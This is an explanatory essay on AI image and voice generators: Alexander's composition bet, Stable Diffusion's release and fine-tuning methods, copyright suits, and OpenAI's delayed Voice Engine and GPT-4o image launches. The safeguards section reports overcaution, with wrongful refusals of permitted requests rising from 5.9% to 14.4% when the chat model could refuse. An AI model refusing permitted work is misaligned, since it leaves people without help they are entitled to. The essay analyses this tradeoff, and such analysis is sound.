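- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, passed none of the prompts. Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had let him try the prompts on Imagen, with robots in place of people because Imagen wouldn't draw humans, and he counted three successes. He counted two for Parti, which got a third right in its eleventh picture, one past the limit. He also noted that Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so the model had probably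 been this good before he made the bet. Whatever Imagen's true score, the delay between May and September was a release gap.

Alexander's readers disputed the result, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. The cat was the only picture they clearly accepted. They split five to five on the llama, because its supposed bell looked more like a globe, and none of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Other raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 and preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, whereas Alexander had given Imagen three successes and DALL-E 2 none. He knew what each picture was supposed to contain, which may have helped him see it. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

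In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer generators. Midjourney failed on all 50 pictures. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, getting nine of ten cat pictures and two of ten farmer pictures right, but none of the other thirty. The scores would have been closer together if every requirement had been about equally hard. The model had trouble with particular unusual relations, such as a bell on a tail or a key in a beak.

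Google's Imagen 3 did better at the end of that year. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave it four out of five, based on only four pictures per prompt. Alexander gave three out of five to a set of Imagen 3 pictures from the same month, because he thought the fox had no lipstick and the raven scene wasn't stained glass.

On June 1, 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first shown more than a year before, passed all five prompts on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

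| Date | Generator | Prompts passed, of five | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 or 1 | Alexander; Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4 | Alexander; LessWrong user |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

Without Alexander's generous score for Imagen, the count climbs fairly evenly for three years, with a somewhat larger step at the end if his score for Imagen 3 is right. But the bet gave full credit for one good picture in ten, so the count doesn't distinguish DALL-E 3's farmer, which was right twice in ten, from GPT-4o's, which was right on the first try. Alexander thought that earlier models had been getting some scenes right by coincidence, while GPT-4o "just works". This change in reliability was probably the one that mattered most to users. It is hard to say how abrupt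 it was, because nobody published success rates per picture for both Imagen 3 and GPT-4o.

The dates in the table are also an unreliable record of progress. They show when outsiders could run the prompts, but Google had Imagen and OpenAI had GPT-4o well before then.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of these systems, accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the win showed mastery of composition. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures made to match them. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row, and its first attempt gave the person two arms and the bear two heads.

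Contamination is possible, but it can't explain the whole improvement. Marcus found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2 on a prompt he wrote himself, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. His stronger point is that passing a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that a model can handle harder ones. Alexander had found the same thing when GPT-4o failed a prompt that combined the fox, the lipstick, the basketball and the raven with its key in one scene and added a newspaper with a specified headline.

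Longer requests would fail more often even if the model were good at every part. With ten independent requirements and 95% accuracy on each, four in ten pictures would contain a mistake. The chance of four failures in a row would then be under 3%, so Marcus's result suggests that some of his requirements were much harder than others. A five-legged dog is unlike almost every dog in the training data, and the earlier experiments with rare concepts found that performance falls sharply when examples are scarce.

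On this evidence, image models improved a great deal at composition between 2022 and 2025 but did not master it. The bet's five prompts tested one level of difficulty, and models would have succeeded later on a harder set. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

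## The public release of Stable Diffusion in 2022

The bet on composition compared one generator with the next, but much of what Stable Diffusion's users gained in the first six months came without a new base model. Outsiders had the model's weights, so they were able to find cheap ways to make it draw a particular dog, keep to an illustrator's style or copy the pose of a stick figure.

### Waiting lists and unreleased models

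OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. It began inviting a million people from the list in July and dropped the list in late September. Google announced Imagen in May and Parti in June but released neither, citing possible misuse and the social biases in pictures scraped from the web.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the work on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, a start-up, provided much of the computing power. Just over a thousand researchers got access first, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). On 22 August, Stability AI published the weights for anyone to download. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that the one crucial difference from DALL-E was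 that people could run the model on their own computers and use it commercially.

The release closed a gap between what laboratories had and what the public could use, but it did not go beyond what laboratories already had. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by Rombach and Esser, warns that the model cannot render legible text and does badly on requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. Two months earlier, the largest Parti model had correctly rendered the text on a sign.

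Stability AI also gave up most of its control over how people used the model. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety filter that was on by default but had settings users could readily adjust. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reported that the local version ran without restrictions, while the web version blocked prompts likely to produce sexual or violent pictures. Unlike OpenAI, which could change or withdraw DALL-E 2 at any time, Stability AI could not recall files that people had already copied, even when some used them to make sexual images of real people.

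The model card reports that training used 150,000 processor-hours on A100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chips at the time. The developers used 256 of them, so training would have taken about 24 days if all ran continuously. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, estimated the market price at $600,000, or $4 per processor-hour. The card's step counts imply that the version released in August had processed about 2.4 billion noisy pictures, counting repeats.

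Running the finished model takes far less. According to a copy of the original instructions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the network that removes noise has 860 million weights and the text encoder has 123 million. Together they fill about 4 GB of memory at four bytes per weight, or about 2 GB at two bytes. Generating a picture takes more memory. The instructions specify a graphics card with at least 10 GB, while Stability AI's release post gives 6.9 GB. Many gaming computers had such a card.

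### Four additions

Textual inversion adds a word to the model's vocabulary. Rinon Gal and colleagues described it in *An Image is Worth One Word*, published three weeks before Stable Diffusion's public release, and tested it on an earlier model of the same family. The user supplies three to five pictures of an object, such as a clay cat, and invents a word for it. The program then trains on these pictures as usual, but adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new word, which has 768 entries in Stable Diffusion. The user can then use the word in an ordinary prompt, for example to ask for the clay cat on a beach.

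DreamBooth also starts from three to five pictures but changes the network itself. Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues, most of them at Google, published it on 25 August 2022. They pair the pictures with a phrase such as "a [V] dog", where V is a rare string of letters, and continue training for about 1,000 steps. With so few examples, the network might start to draw every dog as this one. To prevent that, the method also trains on dogs that the model drew before fine-tuning:

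total error = error on the user's pictures + λ × error on the model's own pictures of dogs

DreamBooth is a method for training an image model to depict a particular subject from a few photos. Google's team first built it on Imagen, which the public could not use, but their paper explained the method and Stable Diffusion's weights were already available. Outsiders combined the two within weeks. In December 2022, the app Lensa, built on Stable Diffusion, went viral by turning people's selfies into "magic avatars".

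LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheaper and its results easier to share. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it for language models in 2021, and the developer Simo Ryu adapted it to Stable Diffusion in late 2022. A layer's weights form a large table of numbers, W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

new weights = W + B × A

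If W is a 768-by-768 matrix, it contains 589,824 numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they contain 6,144, about 1% as many. The user can therefore save a new style or character as a file of a few megabytes and share it with anyone who has the base model.

ControlNet lets the user guide a picture with another picture, such as an outline, a depth map or a stick figure. Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala of Stanford published it in February 2023. They froze the original network, copied about half of it, and trained the copy to process the guiding picture. The copy feeds into the original through connections whose weights all start at zero, so at first the combined system behaves exactly like the original. For thousands of training steps, the output doesn't follow the guiding picture. Then it abruptly starts to, usually within the first 10,000 steps. The researchers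 call this "sudden convergence".

The table compares the reported compute for each method with the 150,000 processor-hours used in the original training. The LoRA row describes a recipe Hugging Face published for imitating a set of Pokémon pictures.

| Method | Pictures used | Computing reported | Share of original processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 3 to 5 | about 2 hours on two V100s | 0.003% |
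| DreamBooth | 3 to 5, plus up to about 1,000 the model generates | 5 minutes on one A100 | 0.00006% |
| LoRA | 833 | about 5 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti | 0.003% |
| ControlNet, surface angles | about 25,000 | 100 A100-hours | 0.07% |
| ControlNet, outlines | 3 million | 600 A100-hours | 0.4% |

The V100 and the 2080 Ti are slower than the A100, so the shares for textual inversion and LoRA are somewhat too high. DreamBooth's share is probably too low, because five minutes is barely enough for 1,000 training steps and leaves no time to generate the extra pictures. The share would still be below 0.001% if the process took another hour. At Mostaque's price of $4 an hour, the DreamBooth training costs about 33 cents and the outline ControlNet costs $2,400.

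### Did fine-tuning create these abilities?

A sceptic can reply that none of this was hidden in Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning is training, and training is how a model gets its abilities. Before fine-tuning, no prompt would reliably have produced a stranger's dog, so it seems odd to say the model could already draw it.

The objection is right that the photographs supplied the dog's appearance. But suppose all four show the dog on a sofa, and the fine-tuned model then generates an image of it swimming, seen from the side, in the style of an old oil painting. The photographs contain nothing about water or brushwork, so the model must have got both from its original training, along with most of the information it uses to depict a moving dog.

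The methods' failures support this division. Ruiz and colleagues found that dogs and cats were easier to learn than rarer subjects, which the model sometimes couldn't show in as many variations. This difference would be hard to explain if the model learned mostly from the few photographs used in fine-tuning. Gal and colleagues found that textual inversion often captured an object's general character but had trouble with its precise shape, as one would expect from a method that can only call up what the frozen network can already draw.

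ControlNet is harder to classify as capability overhang because it added a new ability. Stable Diffusion previously had no input for an outline, and three million pictures and 600 hours of training are enough to teach a network a good deal. ControlNet can even make up for some of the base model's weaknesses. A user who supplies the outlines of large letters can get a readable sign because the outlines already contain the spelling. The frozen Stable Diffusion network still draws the image, with ControlNet guiding it to follow the outline.

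The earlier contrast between fine-tuning on a few dozen pictures and on a million suggests a practical test, which is to compare the amount of added training with the original. By this standard, DreamBooth comes close to pure elicitation. It used less than a hundred-thousandth of the original computing, too little to have repeated much of what the original training achieved. ControlNet used 0.4%, so its added training could have taught the model more.

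The test has limits, though. A low ratio shows that most of the work was already done, but a small addition can still supply something essential, as the small letter-aware encoders did for spelling. The ratio also depends on how long the base model took to train. The same 600 hours would be 0.004% of the training time of a model that took 100 times as many hours, although they might teach it just as much. It is therefore better to report the absolute number of hours as well.

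A better method can also reduce the amount of training an ability is known to need. Stability AI trained a version of Stable Diffusion 2 to follow depth maps, using over 12 million pictures and, according to Zhang and colleagues, thousands of A100-hours. Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet for the same job in five days with 200,000 pictures and one consumer graphics card. Twelve people who had studied examples from both systems tried to tell the two systems' pictures apart and were right about 52% of the time, close to guessing. Anyone applying the test before ControlNet would have concluded that following depth maps took a lot of new training. Any measured ratio is therefore only an upper limit on the added training an ability needs.

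For these reasons, it seems best to state an elicitation gap relative to a budget, such as what someone could get from the model for $1 or for $3,000. Before publishing weights, a developer needs to know what users could make the model do within their means, whether or not the model already counts as having that capability. Textual inversion and LoRA were both public when Stable Diffusion came out, and DreamBooth followed three days later, so Stability AI could have foreseen at least some of what happened next.

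### Gains as equivalent training compute

The cost of an addition says nothing about how much it improves the model. Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for that, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement without the addition. If P(C) is the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, and an addition raises its score to P*, the gain is the number k for which

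P(k × C) = P*

For example, if an addition raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and reaching 60% without it would have taken five times the training compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated this gain from published results for tools, prompting methods, ways of choosing among several answers, and other additions. Most gave gains of more than 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some gave more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and the same is true of all the additions in the table above.

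Their evidence comes mainly from language models, and they estimated the gains from other people's results without new experiments. The numbers therefore can't be applied directly to image generators. The idea could still work for qualities that improve with scale, such as how well a picture matches its prompt. Researchers would need to train the same image model with several amounts of computing, have people rate the results, and find which amount matched the improved version's ratings.

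Compute-equivalent gain does not work as a measure for the best-known uses of these four methods. Ten times as much training on the same data would not teach Stable Diffusion what a stranger's dog looks like, and no amount of training would add an input for stick figures. In such cases the formula has no solution or gives an infinite gain, and an infinite gain makes a 33-cent procedure look more impressive than any benchmark result. The measure suits tasks that the base model can already do to some degree. For a new subject or a new kind of control, the cost and reliability of the result are more informative.

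### The copyright cases

The law has moved much more slowly than the people adapting the model. The artist Sarah Andersen and others sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, five months after the release, and later added Runway as a defendant. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain and the United States. As of late 2026, courts had not settled whether the developers were allowed to train on the pictures they used, or whether the trained model is itself an unlawful copy of those pictures.

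The second question resembles the dispute over hidden abilities because both depend on what the weights contain. The main training set had about two billion captioned pictures. The model has roughly two bytes of weights for each, so it cannot have stored them all in any recognisable form. It did store some. The developers had not removed duplicates from the data, and the model card reports some memorisation of pictures that appear repeatedly. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures and recovered about 100 near-copies.

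In Britain, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the copying had happened there. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability AI did not deny using Getty's pictures, but its witnesses said all the training took place on computers abroad. Getty's remaining copyright argument was that the model was an infringing copy brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. In a passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), a law firm, the judge held that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about its watermark, which had appeared in some early outputs.

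The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point in December 2025. *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (Pinsent Masons, 2026) reported that the case was about to go before the Court of Appeal. *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (The Legal 500, 2026), dated 23 November, still described the appeal as current.

Getty's American case is at an earlier stage, partly because Getty withdrew it from a Delaware court in August 2025 and refiled it in California. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed one of seven claims, which concerned false copyright information in the distorted watermarks, but allowed Getty to rewrite it. Stability AI had not asked the court to dismiss the main copyright claim. The trial is scheduled for January 2028, according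 to *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed the main copyright claims in the artists' case to proceed. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, he noted that the claims about the model itself depend on whether it contains the artists' works in some form, and left that question for a later stage. The trial was then due to begin on 8 September 2026, but the judge has since granted two delays at the artists' request, and there is now no trial date. The hearing that could decide the main issues without a trial has moved to 29 September 2027, more than five years after Stable Diffusion's release, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

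Clough (2026), in *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, reported another claim, by the car-photography company Evox, in July. American judges have already ruled on training in cases about books and language models. In one, against Anthropic, the court found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) describes the $1.5 billion settlement that followed. Those rulings may influence the image cases, although an image generator that competes with the photographers and illustrators whose work it was trained on could fare worse on market harm, one of the factors in fair use.

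Even a clear ruling would close only part of this gap in the rules. The High Court found that offering the weights for download in Britain counts as importing them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. If Getty wins its appeal, other sites that host the model could face similar claims. But people who downloaded the model in 2022 would still have their copies and could fine-tune them.

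## OpenAI's delayed releases of voice cloning and GPT-4o image generation

Unlike Stability AI, which gave up control of Stable Diffusion by letting anyone copy the weights, OpenAI kept control of two of its systems. In late 2022 it built Voice Engine, which imitates a voice from a short recording, and it still offers that ability only to selected customers. In May 2024 it showed images made by GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but ChatGPT users couldn't make their own with the model until ten months later.

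The two delays had very different effects. A rival was already selling voice cloning to the public for $5 a month when OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, whereas 130 million people used GPT-4o's image generator in the first week after its release.

### Voice Engine since 2022

OpenAI announced Voice Engine on 29 March 2024. According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the model needed only some text and a single 15-second recording to produce natural speech that closely resembled the speaker. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would probably make for a given text. To imitate a new voice, it uses diffusion to generate speech close to how the person in the sample would say the text.

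Unlike DreamBooth, Voice Engine needs no fine-tuning to copy a new voice. Any working version of the model could copy a stranger's voice from a sample, so OpenAI had to control who could supply one. OpenAI made Voice Engine available in ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and to programmers from November, but only with preset voices based on professional actors. Many people therefore listened to Voice Engine for months before learning that it could imitate anyone.

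OpenAI began showing the prototype to policymakers in the summer of 2023 and started private tests with partner companies late that year. BGR, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI had planned to offer the model to 100 developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, and had already set prices, but postponed the launch. The test partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices.

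OpenAI kept the name it had planned, Custom Voices. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to the feature, though only for eligible customers, and that restriction was still in place in October 2026. An approved customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent, along with a sample in the same voice, and can create at most 20 voices this way. Any customer of OpenAI's programming interface (API) can create a voice from a written description, but that doesn't copy a particular person. OpenAI's guide to these features doesn't mention Voice Engine, so it is unclear whether the 2022 model is still in use.

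### Rivals, misuse and the robocall ruling

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper on VALL-E, the voice-cloning predecessor of VALL-E 2, but did not release the model. Later that month, the start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice generator to the public. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were using it to imitate celebrities saying racist and violent things. In one clip, an imitation of the actor Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*, according to the technology site Motherboard. ElevenLabs responded by restricting cloning to paying customers, whom it could trace more easily.

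The payment requirement did not prevent the best-known case a year later. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recount in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, was behind the calls. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which sold instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Kramer was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls was fined $1 million. Kramer also faced two dozen criminal charges, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025.

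Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024. More precisely, the FCC ruled that an existing law on "artificial" voices covered AI clones, so callers need the recipient's consent in advance. The ruling came within weeks of the Biden call but about a year after ElevenLabs opened to the public. It covered phone calls but not clips posted online.

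OpenAI's preview came seven weeks after the ruling and 14 months after the first ElevenLabs scandal. Almost four years after OpenAI developed Voice Engine, most people still cannot use it. For voice cloning in general, the release gap lasted only weeks, because a competitor soon released the same kind of capability. OpenAI could not control this general gap, which determines when the public can clone voices.

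### How often clones fool listeners

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. In the first of their two experiments, 304 people heard two clips in succession, with different words, and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener always answered "same". When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For real recordings of two people with similar voices, the median was only 11%, so the listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

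In the second experiment, 300 other people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They misjudged 33% of the real voices and 39% of the clones. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and people did better with longer ones, so the 40-second Biden call would have given a suspicious listener more evidence. But most people who answer the phone are not listening for signs of AI, so the first experiment is the better guide to fraud.

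Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. They cloned 40 speakers with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each, and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings. Fifty British listeners called 58% of the clones human, against 62% of the real voices. In a second experiment, 50 new listeners heard the same recordings mixed with generic artificial voices that did not copy anyone, and found the generic voices much easier to recognise as artificial. They called 39% of the generic voices human, against 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices.

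Because some people answer "human" more readily than others, the researchers also calculated a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of 0 means that the listener cannot tell real voices from clones. The average d′ was 0.10 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second, and only the second was significantly different from zero. The average percentages from Barrington's second experiment imply a d′ of about 0.7. Lavan's clones may have been harder to recognise because they came from longer samples and because editing removed breaths and noises that listeners could have used as clues.

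| Experiment | Listeners | Real voices judged correctly | Artificial voices judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington, single clips | 300 | 67% | 61% |
| Lavan, real voices and clones | 50 | 62% | 42% |
| Lavan, clones in the mixed experiment | 50 | 72% | 30% |

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played Lavan's real and cloned recordings to 172 people aged 18 to 30. After hearing labelled examples and doing three practice trials with feedback, the listeners were better than chance at telling the two apart, but their confidence in a judgement did not track whether it was right.

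The largest of the follow-ups is an online game by Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. It collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players on 138 systems, and the researchers compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Players recognised 71% of the fakes, almost the same as the 73% in 2021. This average hides a large difference between systems, since players recognised only 61% of the fakes from commercial services but 75% of those from one older type of system. Accuracy on real speech fell from 73% to 64%. The researchers conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings. (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.)

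Lavan's results suggest another explanation for the fall. Listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the other clips were clones. People doubt the real clips in a test more when the fakes are better. Müller and Choong's participants were also playing a game about spotting fakes, so their answers don't show how much people distrust an ordinary phone call.

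The speakers in Barrington's and Lavan's experiments were strangers to the listeners, and people might be better at recognising a fake of someone familiar. There is little evidence on this, but *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and judged it correctly only 37% of the time.

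Practice may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to cloned speech but did not make them better at identifying it. Müller and Choong's players scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, though some of that gain may have come from weaker players quitting sooner.

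### Pictures from inside a language model

Before March 2025, ChatGPT made pictures with DALL-E 3, a separate diffusion model. The language model wrote a description and passed it to DALL-E 3, so any detail of the conversation that was missing from the description could not affect the picture. GPT-4o works differently. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes it as a single neural network that accepts text, audio, images and video, and can produce text, audio and images. It is also autoregressive, which means that it generates each piece of its output from the pieces before it:

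p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, which can be a piece of a word or a piece of a picture. If a user uploads a photograph of a cat, discusses it and then asks for a picture, the tokens of the new picture can depend on the photograph and the whole discussion. This is why the user can ask for a hat and then a different background and still get the same cat.

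OpenAI has disclosed little more about the design. The first example in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is a generated photograph of a whiteboard with a diagram on it. OpenAI's prompt supplied the words of the diagram, which run from tokens to a transformer (the type of network used in language models), then to diffusion, and finally to pixels. This suggests that the language model works out a compressed version of the picture and a diffusion model fills in the detail. If so, GPT-4o combines the two methods rather than simply replacing diffusion. However, the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) calls the image generator autoregressive and does not mention a diffusion stage, so the diagram is only a hint about the design.

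Generating pictures token by token cannot alone explain the improvement, because Google's Parti did the same in 2022 and had trouble drawing the right number of apples. In the launch post, OpenAI also credits "aggressive post-training", meaning further training after the main run. It claims that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. The examples warrant caution because OpenAI labelled many of them "best of 8" or "best of ~16". A prompt that works one time in four will produce at least one good picture in eight attempts about 90% of the time.

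### Ten months between demonstration and release

OpenAI released GPT-4o image generation on 25 March 2025. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison (2025) noted that the release came more than ten months after the first examples, which had already looked impressive, and that Google's Gemini had offered a similar feature first.

OpenAI was still developing GPT-4o's image generation for at least part of the ten months between showing it in May 2024 and releasing it. ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the improvement to about a year of work. The released version was therefore probably better than the one shown in May 2024, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much better because no outsider could test the earlier version.

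OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that more than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures, or about five each, in the first week of GPT-4o image generation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* adds that ChatGPT sign-ups peaked at a million an hour, and that the surge coincided with a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

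These figures measure how many people tried the feature, not how far the technology had advanced. People had been able to imitate an illustrator's style with a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion for more than two years, but they needed some technical knowledge and the right files. GPT-4o let them upload a photograph to an app they already used and ask for the change in a sentence. The apparent leap in capability was therefore partly the closing of a use gap.

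Independent tests also show a real improvement. GPT-4o was the first generator to pass all five prompts in the three-year bet on composition. The Decoder reported that it followed prompts much more precisely than the other available models, and that the new version of Midjourney did significantly worse in direct comparison. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* lists the remaining weaknesses, including small or rotated type, non-English text, counting, and the positions of pieces on a game board.

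How long rivals took to catch up depends on the test. In April 2025, ByteDance claimed that its Seedream 3.0 had taken first place, narrowly ahead of GPT-4o, in a public ranking where people choose the better of two pictures. In August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, widely known as "nano banana", which took first place for image editing in a similar ranking. By these rankings, OpenAI's lead lasted between a few weeks and five months, less than the time between OpenAI's demonstration of the feature and its release.

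### Safeguards at the launch

OpenAI described three main checks in the addendum. The chat model can refuse a request. If it doesn't, classifiers can block the prompt before the image model runs. More classifiers and a reasoning model then examine the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI still used checks before and after generation in a later system, ChatGPT Images 2.5.

OpenAI tested these checks on three sets of prompts. In the table, "safe" is the share of cases in which the system did not produce a forbidden picture, and "allowed" is the share in which it did not refuse a permitted request.

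| Source of prompts | Safe, filters only | Safe, with chat refusals | Allowed, filters only | Allowed, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated attacks | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse cut the failure rate from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI chose the prompts to cover risky subjects, so the failure rates are not estimates for all 700 million pictures. Still, a small failure rate can mean many harmful pictures when this many people use a system.

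According to the addendum, the system at launch also blocked requests to edit photographs of children or to imitate living artists by name. Each picture carried metadata identifying it as AI-generated, and OpenAI had an internal tool to help determine whether its products had made a given picture.

OpenAI relaxed other rules. It had tried to stop the DALL-E models from depicting any public figure, but it allowed GPT-4o to depict adult ones unless they opted out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behavior, describes this as a move away from blanket refusals and towards preventing real-world harm. The product released after the delay was therefore less restricted in some ways, possibly because more precise filters made OpenAI willing to allow more.

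### When a delay produces a visible jump

The two cases suggest that holding a system back makes progress look sudden to the public only if nobody else releases the same ability first. OpenAI kept Voice Engine's cloning feature private for over a year, but ElevenLabs already offered voice cloning, so the preview added little to what people could do. The release of GPT-4o's image generator moved most ChatGPT users from DALL-E 3 to a much better system overnight.

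TechRadar's *OpenAI unveiled image generation for 4o* (2025) reported that Google had added the same kind of image generation to Gemini shortly before OpenAI's launch, but in AI Studio, a tool mainly for developers. A rival's earlier release prevents a visible jump only if the rival's product is about as good and the public comes across it.

### The case for delay and the case against it

The case for delay is that a company can build safeguards before people misuse its product. ElevenLabs added restrictions after its users had made abusive clips. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI argued that any wide release of voice cloning should include a check that the speaker had consented and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. By late 2026 it had the consent check, although its guide to custom voices does not mention a no-go list. People also kept some of the benefits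 of Voice Engine during the delay, because they could still have text read aloud in the preset voices.

OpenAI's size strengthens this argument. Someone who wanted to clone a voice in 2023 could go to ElevenLabs, but most people had never heard of it. GPT-4o's image generator showed in its first week how quickly a ChatGPT feature can reach people who would not have looked for it elsewhere. Unrestricted voice cloning in ChatGPT could have added a good deal of impulsive misuse, even though determined fraudsters already had a tool.

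OpenAI also wanted to give society time to adapt. It urged banks to phase out voice authentication, and it called for public education and better ways to trace the origin of recordings. The case against delay is much stronger here, because restricting Voice Engine could not protect a bank's customers from clones that other companies were selling, and it did not stop the Biden call.

The delays also had drawbacks. OpenAI's partners used Voice Engine to restore the speech of a young patient with a brain tumour, from a video recorded for a school project. People outside this small group of partners could not use it this way, although some could have used a rival's tool. The delay to GPT-4o image generation meant that, between May 2024 and March 2025, independent researchers could see only the pictures OpenAI chose to show. They could not measure how often the system failed or how easily people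 could misuse it.

Delay seems justified when a company uses the time for specific safeguards it can build itself, such as OpenAI's consent check, and meanwhile gives outside testers access. Delay is a poor way to give banks or voters time to prepare once a competitor already sells the same ability.

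## Veo 3 and the visual tasks it was not trained for

In July 2025, Google released Veo 3, a model that generates short video clips, to paying customers. Two months later, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that it could also sharpen blurred photographs, outline the objects in them and solve mazes. Any customer could have typed the same prompts, so Google wasn't withholding these abilities. The study is therefore a good test of whether a commercial model can have an overhang in Jack Clark's sense, meaning an ability nobody has tested for.

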